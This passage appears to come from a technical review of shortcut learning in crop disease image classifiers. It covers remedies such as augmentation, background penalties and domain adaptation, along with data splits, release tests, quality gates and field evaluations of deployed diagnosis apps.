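Reducing reliance on image-quality cues requires changing the leaf as well as the background. During training, software can blur each picture by a random amount, multiply its colour channels by random factors, or save it again at a random JPEG quality. The label stays the same, so these properties become less useful for predicting it.

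The random changes have to be large compared with the difference between the classes. Suppose the red channel is 10% weaker in every picture of disease A than in pictures of disease B, and this difference alone separates the two perfectly. The software then multiplies the red channel of each picture by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. A's red levels now range from 0.72 to 1.08 times B's original level, and B's range from 0.80 to 1.20 times that level. The best rule based on red level alone is still right 65% of the time. A wider range of factors would bring this closer to 50%.

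Random blurring is less effective. If all the pictures of class A are blurred and those of class B are sharp, random blurring still leaves some very sharp pictures, all of which show class B. Blurring the class B pictures until they match would remove the difference in sharpness, but it would also erase fine detail, and growers' photographs would then need to be blurred in the same way. Compression has a similar problem, because saving a file again does not restore what the first compression removed.

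Changing the colours of training images does harm when colour is itself a symptom. A patch of healthy leaf might have red, green and blue values of 100, 130 and 60. Multiplying red by 1.2 and green by 0.8 gives 120, 104 and 60, which looks brownish, but the label is still "healthy". A network trained on many such pictures learns to give less weight to overall discolouration. Spots keep much of their contrast with the tissue around them, so accuracy should suffer mostly on diseases that discolour the whole leaf, such as tungro. A team can limit the harm by using only colour casts that real cameras and weather produce, and should also report accuracy for each disease separately.

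Paul's rice study is the closest test of this remedy, although it lists only flips, rotations and colour shifts, not blur or compression. Its "strong augmentation" raised the average transfer score from 0.436 to 0.506 and improved 15 of the 18 comparisons, all with a single seed. Paul considers this the study's most reliable result, but it has serious problems.

The description of ordinary training lists the same flips, rotations and colour shifts, so it is unclear what the strong version added. The reported statistics are also inconsistent. Paul reports a test statistic of 120 and p < 0.001 from a signed-rank test, which compares the sizes of the gains and losses. If all 18 scores changed, that statistic gives a p-value of about 0.13. It would give p < 0.001 if 15 scores had improved and three had stayed the same, but Paul also reports that one got slightly worse. A single gain of 0.41,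 from BRRI to RiceLeafBD, accounts for about a third of the average improvement.

### Training on lesions alone

A more radical approach is to show the network mainly the diseased tissue. Gupta, Chakraborty and Rameshan (2023) tried two versions of this in *Analysis of Learned Features and Framework for Potato Disease Detection*, training on field photographs from India's Central Potato Research Institute to distinguish early blight, late blight and healthy leaves.

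Their first system was an object detector trained with boxes around individual disease spots or whole healthy leaves. It labeled each photograph using the boxes it predicted with more than 80% confidence. It was 96.95% accurate on other photographs from the same institute and 84.76% accurate on PlantVillage's laboratory images.

The second was an attention network, which calculates a map of important regions and uses it to weight its own features. It reached 94.17% on the institute's photographs. For laboratory images, the paper's introduction gives 81.65%, but its results table gives 85.66%, which matches the published counts of right and wrong answers. The network trained on leaves with the background removed. Its labels gave only the disease names, not the locations of lesions, so it was limited to lesions only to the extent that its attention map found them.

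Gupta and colleagues did not train an ordinary network on the same photographs for comparison. They refer to their earlier networks, which averaged about 90% on the collections they were trained on and below 50% on others. Those averages combine several training collections and directions of transfer, and transfer from cluttered field pictures to clean laboratory ones may be easier than the reverse.

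The boxes may also have introduced a new cue, because disease boxes contained a spot and healthy boxes contained a whole leaf. Wang suspected a similar difference in box size when investigating the grape detector. On PlantVillage, the potato detector labelled 41 of the 152 healthy leaves "early blight", but this alone does not show that box size was the reason.

### Penalising the use of marked regions

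An expert can also leave the pictures as they are and mark the regions that the classifier should ignore. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied this to sugar beet. They cut discs 2 cm wide from healthy leaves and from leaves infected with Cercospora leaf spot, laid them on agar, a nutrient gel, and took hyperspectral images of them over five days. Such images record many narrow bands of light, including some invisible to the eye, and the researchers derived ordinary colour pictures from them. In each split of the data, they put all pictures of a disc in either the training set or the test set.

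A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% accuracy, but its Grad-CAM maps showed that it identified infected samples largely by the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected discs did reflect light differently, but a plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. The team therefore marked everything outside the leaf tissue as irrelevant.

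They then retrained the network with an additional penalty:

loss = −Σₙ c(yₙ) log pₙ(yₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [A(n, d) × ∂(Σₖ cₖ log pₙ(k)) / ∂h(n, d)]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual classification loss for each picture n, with a weight c for each class to compensate for unequal class sizes. In the second term, h(n, d) is a value in the last convolutional layer at position d, and A(n, d) is 1 on the background and 0 on the leaf. The derivative measures how much a small change in that value would alter the predicted log-probabilities. The second term therefore penalizes sensitivity to the background but not to the leaf. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

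The team tested the result by replacing the background in the test pictures with a uniform average. The figures are balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies for healthy and infected samples), so guessing gives 50%.

| Background in the test pictures | Ordinary training (%) | With the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 95 |
| Average of the training backgrounds | 81 | 87 |
| Average of the whole training images | 50 | 82 |

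The penalty clearly reduced the network's dependence on the agar but may not have ended it. Accuracy still fell by 8 and 13 points when the agar was removed, though the unfamiliar flat background may have caused some of that drop. The method worked less well on ordinary colour pictures, which is a serious limitation for classifiers that growers use with a phone. The team tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000 and found none that gave acceptable maps in every training run.

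The mask also covers only the background. A network could avoid the penalty and still rely on leaf veins or a colour cast on the tissue, and penalising this would require a lesion mask for every diseased picture. The team chose λ₁ by looking at attribution maps, so the weaknesses of those maps also affect the method.

Schramowski and colleagues also describe a method that does not need gradients. It makes copies of a training picture, randomises the part an expert marked as irrelevant, and keeps the label. For leaves, this amounts to training with random backgrounds. They tested the method on small pictures of clothing with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade matched the label in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 48%. Adding one altered copy per training picture raised this to 82%, and three or more copies gave 85%, the same as a penalty.

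In later work, the network itself determines which region to alter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, search each training picture for a set of regions whose removal pushes the network towards a competing class. They fill these regions with blurred or averaged content and train on both versions with the original label:

loss = loss(original picture) + λ × loss(altered picture)

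Attribution-guided counterfactual augmentation is meant to stop a network from depending on a single feature, so that it can still recognise a swan whose head is hidden. Chen and colleagues report gains of 5.70% on ImageNet and 18.04% on ImageNet-R with a CLIP model. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

Chen and colleagues did not test their method on crop images, where it could backfire. If a leaf has only one lesion, the method may cover it and still train the network to answer "late blight". The network would then have to find evidence elsewhere, possibly in the background. They include a check that the altered picture keeps its meaning, but for leaves this check would have to recognise the disease. Having an expert mark the background as irrelevant avoids the problem.

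### Adapting to unlabelled field photographs

Unsupervised adaptation encourages a classifier to use features that take similar values in labelled laboratory photographs and unlabelled field photographs. This can weaken a cue such as grey paper, which is common in the laboratory and rare in the field, but it does not protect against a cue that both collections share.

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *From Laboratory to Field*, built such a method for crops, called MSUN, on a ResNet-50. The network first predicts a probability for every class on each field photograph. For each disease, the program then compares the features of laboratory pictures with those of field photographs that probably show the same disease, and training reduces the distance between them. The full loss is

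loss = classification loss on laboratory pictures + λ × distance between features + γ × entropy on field photographs

Entropy, −Σₖ p(k) log p(k), is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The last term therefore pushes the network towards confident answers on field photographs.

Wu and colleagues trained on PlantVillage pictures and adapted the network to four field collections in turn:

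| Field collection | Classes | Accuracy without adaptation (%) | Accuracy with MSUN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlantDoc, cropped leaves | 27 | 30.78 | 56.06 |
| Apple | 3 | 39.27 | 72.31 |
| Maize | 4 | 75.96 | 96.78 |
| Tomato | 5 | 21.46 | 50.58 |

The gain of 25 points on PlantDoc is large, but part of it may come from recognising the crop rather than the disease. When the classifier had to distinguish only the diseases of one crop, gains ranged from 4 points for apple to 18.5 for tomato. The averages also obscure failures on individual diseases. In the separate tomato collection, accuracy rose from 6% to 81% on Septoria leaf spot but only from 1.25% to 3.28% on late blight. The reported maize total of 96.78% looks wrong, because the accuracies for the four classes (80%, 94%, 85% and 100%) average about 90%.

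Wu and colleagues describe no separate field photographs for the final test, so they seem to have adapted the network to the same photographs they used to measure its accuracy. They also chose λ and γ by comparing accuracies on PlantDoc, which requires the labels that the method is supposed to do without. Using the network's predictions in training could also reinforce its mistakes. If the network takes bare soil for a sign of late blight, the method may treat field photographs with bare soil as late blight, and the entropy term would make the network more confident in that mistake.

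Newer results are mixed. The simpler adaptation methods that Xiang and colleagues tested on PlantDoc recovered at most 5 points. In Paul's rice study, adaptive batch normalisation lowered ResNet-50's macro-F1 in all six directions, by 0.119 on average, and EfficientNet-B0's by 0.060, while raising MobileNetV2's by 0.013. The harm tended to be greater when disease proportions differed more between the two collections (rank correlation 0.62). A plausible reason is that having more tungro in a collection changes its average features, and the method corrects for this change as if it came from photography.

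### Ten labelled photographs per disease

Training on labelled images from other sources does not reliably help. Paul trained on two rice collections and tested on the third, and performance did not recover. New images can bring new biases, as Noyan warned about extensions of PlantVillage.

Training with labelled photographs from the place where the classifier will be used has worked better. Nogami and colleagues used 223,073 photographs of cucumber, tomato and aubergine leaves from 23 fields. The training and test photographs came from different fields or, for a few diseases, different seasons. They then added ten labelled photographs per disease from the test fields to the training data and excluded them from the test.

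Their method, TMPS, compares each training picture with one example of every disease and draws pictures of the same disease closer together in the network's features. In 70% of cases the example comes from the new fields, so the few photographs from there have a large influence. Macro-F1 in per cent:

| Crop | No photographs from the test fields | Ten per disease added to ordinary training | TMPS |
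|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | 47.7 | 64.9 | 77.2 |
| Tomato | 61.5 | 72.1 | 78.3 |
| Aubergine | 75.5 | 81.9 | 85.2 |

Simply adding the photographs gave an average gain of 11.4 points, and TMPS gave 18.7. The TMPS figure may be slightly too high, because the team seems to have chosen the 70% based on results from the test pictures.

These gains do not show that the networks use shortcuts less. The ten photographs of a disease may share a day, a camera and a background with the test pictures of that disease, so the network could learn the new field's shortcuts from them. Nogami and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 220,000 images in which networks scored 98.2% to 99.5% on fields they had trained on and 49.6% to 87.6% on others. This may not matter to a grower who uses the classifier on only one farm, at least until conditions change the next season.

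### Evidence that is still missing

| Study | Remedy | Comparison with an untreated network | Test on new sites | Most useful next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | Blacked-out background | Yes | Other collections, with two or three classes | Have an expert check the masks for missing lesions |
| Molhi and colleagues | Mixed backgrounds | On original pictures only | No | Test the untreated network on backgrounds alone |
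| Paul | Colour changes, flips and rotations | Yes, but the difference in training is unclear | Other collections, with two or three classes | Add blur and compression, and report each disease |
| Gupta and colleagues | Boxes around lesions | Not on the same photographs | Laboratory images only | Train an ordinary network on the same photographs |
| Schramowski and colleagues | Penalty on the background | Yes | No | Test colour photographs from fields |
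| Wu and colleagues | Unlabelled field photographs | Yes | Yes, but apparently on the photographs used for adaptation | Keep some field photographs out of adaptation and tuning |
| Nogami and colleagues | Ten labelled photographs per disease | Yes | Yes, after training on photographs from the same sites | Test on later days and on further fields |

None of these studies measured both a remedy's effect on a network's reliance on a cue and its effect on accuracy at sites that had supplied no training pictures. A team could measure both by training networks with and without the remedy, using several seeds for each, then swapping the backgrounds behind the same test leaves and testing all the networks on new farms. If the remedy made predictions change less when backgrounds were swapped but did not improve accuracy on the new farms, the background was probably not the main cause of the errors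 there.

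## Checks before and during use in the field

No remedy reliably removes every shortcut, so a team has to check for remaining ones before growers use the classifier, and again when conditions change. These checks are much easier if the team planned its photography for them.

### Collecting the photographs

The simplest safeguard is to photograph healthy plants and every disease on the same days, with the same phones and against the same backgrounds. For example, a team at a potato farm could pick ten healthy leaves and ten with each of three diseases, then photograph every leaf on both grey and black paper with each of two phones. In these 160 pictures, neither the paper nor the phone would predict the disease. The team should also photograph the leaves in random order. If it photographed early blight in the morning and late blight in the afternoon, the angle of the sun would predict the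 disease.

Many diseases do not occur on the same farm, but the team can photograph each disease on several farms and add healthy plants from every farm, much as Olsen and colleagues took weed-free pictures at each of their sites. A classifier that recognised a farm could still rule out diseases not found there, so farms with more than one disease are especially valuable.

Deliberately infected plots need similar care. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* uses photographs of three tomato diseases in separate plots. The photographs cover two stages of the season and cultivars with different growth habits, which adds variety within each disease, but the soil and surroundings may still differ between plots. A trial could give each disease several small plots placed at random across the field, though some diseases would spread from one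 plot to another.

For every picture, the team should record the leaf, plant, plot, farm, date and time, photographer, phone, background, disease stage and method of diagnosis. *AgroVisNet* catalogued each specimen against its plot record before photographing it, so the pictures can later be grouped by specimen or plot. Phones save the time and their own model name in the image file, but websites and messaging apps often delete this information.

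### Splits by leaf, day, farm and phone

These records allow a team to keep related pictures on the same side of the split between training and test images. The choice of group determines what the test measures:

| Pictures kept together | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Same leaf | Accuracy on new leaves, possibly from a familiar session |
| Same day | Accuracy on new days, possibly on a familiar farm |
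| Same farm | Accuracy on new farms |
| Same phone | Accuracy with new phones |

In *Analysis of Few-Shot Techniques for Fungal Plant Disease Classification*, Egusquiza, Picon and colleagues (2022) split a collection of 121,955 phone pictures by day. The pictures show five crops with 17 diseases and were taken in fields in Germany and Spain between 2014 and 2019. After removing pictures with more than one disease, the team put 80% in the training set, 10% in a validation set for choosing settings and 10% in the test set, keeping all pictures from one day in the same set. This prevents a network from scoring well just by recognising a day's light, but a field that the team visited twice could still appear in both training and test pictures. The team did not report results for a random split, so the effect of grouping by day is unknown for this collection. In Kang's data, excluding whole dates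 lowered the score.

Some of Egusquiza and colleagues' pictures showed hands, with or without blue gloves. If gloves appeared more often in pictures of one disease than in pictures of the others, they would predict that disease. The researchers used the same photography protocol for all crops and examined Grad-CAM maps of test pictures. They concluded that hands, gloves and backgrounds did not affect the network, but they show only example maps for each disease and do not measure how often the maps highlighted a hand. Counting the pictures with gloves in each class would show whether gloves predict the label, and photographing the same leaves with bare and gloved hands would test whether the network uses them.

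A team can hold out both farms and phones for testing. With six farms and three phones, it might hold out two farms and one phone. If every phone took equally many pictures on every farm, 44% of the pictures would come from the four training farms and two training phones. Another 11% would come from the new farms and the new phone. The remaining 44% would pair a new farm with a training phone or a training farm with the new phone, so the team could use them to compare the errors caused by a new farm with those caused by a new phone.

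### A release test in five steps

No published standard seems to set limits for shortcuts in crop classifiers. A team therefore has to choose its own and should write them down before it sees the results, as Wang did for the black rot experiment. One reasonable order starts with the cheapest test:

| Step | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|
| 1. Predict the label from date, farm, phone and simple image measurements | The score within a crop comes close to the classifier's own score on the same split |
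| 2. Hide the leaf, then hide only the lesions | Backgrounds alone clearly beat guessing within a crop, or accuracy hardly falls when the lesions disappear |
| 3. Change the background, phone or image quality for the same leaf | Answers change clearly more often than in the control |
| 4. Test on farms and phones absent from training | Accuracy falls below the limit set in advance |
| 5. Report results by disease, farm and phone | A serious disease or a farm falls below its own limit, or has too few pictures to tell |

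The first step needs only a random forest that predicts the disease labels from the collection records and image measurements, which could include blur, saturation, noise, file size and the colour of the edge pixels. It must use the same data split as the classifier's reported accuracy, to show what else could explain that figure. Kang's forest matched a published model using only the date and time. After a result like that, the model's score is no evidence that it recognises disease, and the team would need new photographs or a stricter split. If the forest only slightly beats guessing, the team can continue and use the third step to test the cues it identifies.

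In the second step, the team should average recall over the classes so that a large class doesn't distort the result. A low score on backgrounds alone doesn't rule out that the classifier relies on backgrounds or image quality.

The third step needs enough leaves to rule out a meaningful effect. Suppose a background from another disease and a control background each change 5% of the answers. With 200 leaves, the 95% interval for the difference is about plus or minus 4 points if the two kinds of change are independent. The team could then rule out an effect of 5 points, but not one of 2 points.

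The fourth step comes closest to what growers will experience, and it can reveal problems that the first three miss. For example, a classifier may pass the first three steps and still fail on new farms because the disease is at an earlier stage there. The team would then need more varied photographs of the disease, and removing backgrounds would not help.

An average can hide very low accuracy on one disease. Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, tested an app that diagnoses cassava diseases in the field without an internet connection. On single leaves, it was right 49% of the time overall. It correctly identified 90% of leaves from symptom-free plants, but only 21% of leaves from plants with cassava brown streak disease. Accuracy also varied with the stage of disease. For cassava mosaic disease, the app was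 right on 83% of leaves from plants with intermediate symptoms and 37% of leaves from plants with mild symptoms.

Results for diseases with few test pictures need particular caution. Even if a classifier gets all 30 test pictures of a disease right, its true error rate for that disease could plausibly be as high as 10%.

### A quality gate in a working advisory service

Many apps check a photograph before using it for diagnosis. In *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (2026), Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues at Digital Green describe in unusual detail how they do this in FarmerChat, their advisory service for smallholders. Farmers often send a photograph without any text. FarmerChat uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the photograph's quality, and sends photographs that pass to Plantix, a commercial crop-diagnosis service.

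The figures cover all photographs up to August 2026, nearly all from Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria:

| Stage | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 1,163,658 | |
| Judged by the quality gate | 821,787 | 70.6% of submitted |
| Rejected | 384,271 | 46.8% of judged |
| Sent to Plantix | 833,681 | 71.6% of submitted |
| Returned without a crop name | 224,939 | 27.0% of sent |

The service still sent Plantix 55,751 rejected photographs, along with nearly all those with no recorded quality decision. Plantix named a crop in 608,742 cases, or 52% of all submissions. It recognises 81 crops, so some failures may be photographs of other crops.

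The gate runs ten checks. Ganesh and colleagues give failure rates for a sample in which half the photographs were rejected, close to the real proportion:

| Check | Failed (%) | Check | Failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content of the picture | 35.7 | Plant present | 26.0 |
| Resolution | 32.8 | Lighting | 25.3 |
| Focus | 32.2 | Orientation | 25.2 |
| Obstruction | 27.7 | Colour balance | 21.6 |
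| Motion blur | 27.6 | Noise | 20.5 |

The rates add up to 275%, so many photographs failed several checks. If accepted photographs passed all ten checks, rejected ones failed five or six on average. The most common failure was in what the photograph showed, which a blur score cannot detect because a photograph of a hand or a farm animal can be sharp.

The gate rejected 45.0% of India's submissions but only 18% to 20% in the other three countries. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that one quality threshold does not suit every country. They may be right, but the denominators include photographs that the gate never checked, so part of the difference could come from how often it ran in each country.

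It is also unknown how many of the rejected photographs were good enough to diagnose. GPT-4o does not always give the same answer when it judges a photograph twice. Digital Green's proposed replacement, a small network, agrees with GPT-4o on 86.8% of test photographs, but this agreement does not show which is right when they disagree. A better test would be to have pathologists examine a random sample of rejected photographs. If they could diagnose 100 of 400, that rate would imply that the gate had rejected about 96,000 usable photographs.

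### What a gate does to accuracy and to shortcuts

Accuracy can mislead when it is measured only on photographs that pass a quality check. Suppose 1,000 growers send one photograph each. The check rejects 450, and the classifier correctly diagnoses 80% of the other 550. The developer can truthfully report 80% accuracy, but only 440 growers, or 44%, receive a correct diagnosis, while 110 receive a wrong one and 450 receive none.

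The gate may still be worthwhile. If the classifier were right on only 30% of the rejected photographs, removing the gate would add 135 correct answers and 315 wrong ones. Its value depends heavily on whether growers try again. If half of the growers whose photographs were rejected took a better one, and the classifier diagnosed 80% of these correctly, the share of growers with a correct answer would rise to 62%. A service should therefore report correct, wrong and missing answers as shares of everyone who sent a photograph.

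A gate can reduce the harm from a shortcut by rejecting photographs with unclear lesions, where the classifier is most likely to rely on the background. But the gate does not change what the classifier has learned. A sharp, well-lit photograph of late blight on paper typical of early blight photographs would pass all ten checks, and the classifier might still label it early blight.

A gate that screens out poor-quality images can reject photos of some diseases more often than others. For example, it might reject a photo of a yellowed plant for poor colour balance. To check this, a team could photograph plants with several diseases in the same session and compare how often the gate rejects photos of each disease.

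### Confident errors and referral

A wrong diagnosis can lead a grower to spray fungicide on an insect problem, and a missed disease may spread before anyone treats it. Confusing insect problems with diseases is a real risk, since insects made up 35.8% of the labelled problems in the FarmerChat data.

Missing a case of disease and spraying a healthy field rarely cost the same. Suppose that spraying a field costs 20 dollars and prevents the entire 200-dollar loss that untreated late blight would cause. Spraying is then worthwhile whenever the probability of late blight is above 10%. If the classifier gives a probability of 5% but the true figure for such photographs is 25%, a grower who trusts it saves 20 dollars on spraying but loses an average of 50 dollars to blight. The kind of overconfidence that Xiang and colleagues measured can therefore cost growers money even when they weigh the risks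 sensibly.

People may also stop checking an app that has usually been right. According to IBTimes UK's *Farmer Follows AI App's Pesticide Advice*, a farmer in Anhui, China, lost nearly 25 acres of sesame seedlings in July 2026 after spraying a mixture an AI app had recommended. The mixture included fomesafen, a herbicide that also kills sesame. He had used the app for about a year and did not consult a technician or try the mixture on a small area first. The app gave written advice rather than diagnosing a photograph, but a confident wrong diagnosis could cause the same kind of loss.

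Potato News Today's *PapaDX brings AI-assisted potato crop diagnosis and weather alerts to the field* (2026) advises growers to have an agronomist, plant pathologist or laboratory confirm any diagnosis that is uncertain or has large financial consequences. Checking only uncertain diagnoses could miss serious errors, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

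Referral helps only if the person consulted is better at diagnosis than the app. Mrisho and colleagues showed 170 cassava pictures to several groups of people and to the Nuru app. Researchers trained in cassava diseases identified 86% correctly, the 2020 version of the app got 65% right, and trained agricultural advisers got 49%. Even experts can't see every infection. Those who inspected 75 plants missed nine of the 44 in which laboratory tests found the brown streak viruses. An uncertain case may therefore need a laboratory test rather than a second look at the same photograph.

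Expert time is also limited. FarmerChat made 46,869 diagnosis calls in the month to 24 July 2026. If it referred 10% of these to experts and each took five minutes to review, the reviews would take about 390 hours a month, which is full-time work for two or three people.

Ganesh and colleagues trained a vision-language model that can prompt the user for another photograph showing a specific view, such as a close-up of a maize plant's inner leaves to look for caterpillars. It did so in 57.5% of test cases, including 1,288 of the 2,452 in which it had already identified the crop and problem correctly, according to the study's labels. Taking another picture may be sensible before an expensive treatment, but some growers will give up if they have to do it this often.

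### Field tests of deployed apps

Independent field evaluations of deployed apps from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and most published tests are small and come from developers. *Development of a Cacao Disease Identification and Management App Using Deep Learning* (2026) compared an app with a cacao technician on 19 pods. The app and technician agreed on 16 (84.2%), but with so few pods the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 94%. They agreed on four of the six pods with black pod rot. *LMRNet* (2026) tested a rice app on three phones with 180 field photographs, 30 for each class. On one phone, the app recognised 29 of the 30 healthy examples, but 30 photographs are too few to show how it performs across many farms.

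Digital Green runs FarmerChat and is developing a replacement for Plantix, which currently supplies the service's diagnoses, so its comparison of Plantix with other models is informative but not independent. On 7,636 photographs, Plantix's answer exactly matched the reference label in 42.6% of cases, and it gave no single diagnosis in 36.0%. When it did give one, it matched about two thirds of the time. Accepting partly matching names raised the overall figure to 53.5%. The reference labels came from a vote among five AI models, not from pathologists. Digital Green's own classifier reached 73.3%, but it was trained mostly on labels from the same panel.

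Other recent apps do not yet have comparable figures. CIRAD's *Identifying plant diseases using artificial intelligence* (2026) announced in June that a disease service from the Pl@ntNet consortium was open for public testing, but did not give its field accuracy. In August, the University of Maryland released the first version of a soybean app for field testing, according to *SoyAI puts instant diagnostic power in soybean farmers' hands* (Cutlip, 2026). Potato News Today found no independently published validation of PapaDX. *GreenAid* (2026) reports 98.74% accuracy for its app on laboratory images but acknowledges that field accuracy is unlikely to match this without further adaptation.

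The PlantwisePlus Blog (2020) describes an older, larger trial of the Plantix app on 900 cases from India's 2019 monsoon season. Experts from the agricultural organisation CABI and two research institutes ran the trial after an 18-month project to improve the app on 19 diseases. CABI was a partner in that project, so the trial was not fully independent. The app initially gave the correct diagnosis in just over 51% of cases. After the team adjusted the app's confidence setting, it returned a list of up to three diseases. The correct disease came first in 75% of cases and appeared somewhere in the list in 80%. It is unclear whether these percentages cover all 900 photographs or only those for which the app returned a list.

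ICRISAT's promotional page *Plant protection application app* puts Plantix's accuracy in farmers' fields above 93%. The 2019 trial, in which ICRISAT's own experts took part, found much lower accuracy. The app may have improved since, but the comparison on FarmerChat photographs gives little support for such a high figure.

### Monitoring after release

A field test applies only to the version and conditions tested. GSMA's *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI* describes Plantix's models as continually updated, so an old result may be too low or too high for the current version. A service that uses an outside supplier's model should keep a fixed set of photographs with confirmed diagnoses and regularly retest the model on them, since the supplier may change it without notice.

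Changing phones can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. When Mrisho and colleagues pointed four phones running the 2018 version of Nuru at the same pictures on a laptop screen, accuracy ranged from 30% to 54%. With the 2020 version and five phones, it ranged from 62% to 68%. Accuracy on the only phone model in both tests, a Tecno Camon CM, rose from 34% to 68%. Photographing a screen is somewhat different from photographing a plant, so when a new phone model becomes popular, a team should also photograph the same leaves with the old and new phones.

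A team can look for some warning signs without confirmed diagnoses by tracking average blur and colour, along with the shares of rejected photographs, missing answers and each disease. It should track these separately for each region and season. Among photographs with a named crop, Plantix called 70.0% healthy in Nigeria but 32.7% in India, so a change in where users live could look like an outbreak. A real outbreak could also be mistaken for a fault in the classifier.

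To measure accuracy itself, the team needs experts to diagnose a random sample of cases, using laboratory tests where necessary. The sample should include rejected photographs and cases that nobody complained about. If accuracy was 80% on 200 photographs before the rainy season and 70% on 200 afterwards, the 95% interval for the drop would run from about 2 to 18 points. The team would then have reason to suspect a real decline but could not measure it precisely. Until it finds the cause, the team could send cases from the affected region to an expert when the diagnosis is uncertain or a mistake would be expensive, and leave the app unchanged elsewhere.
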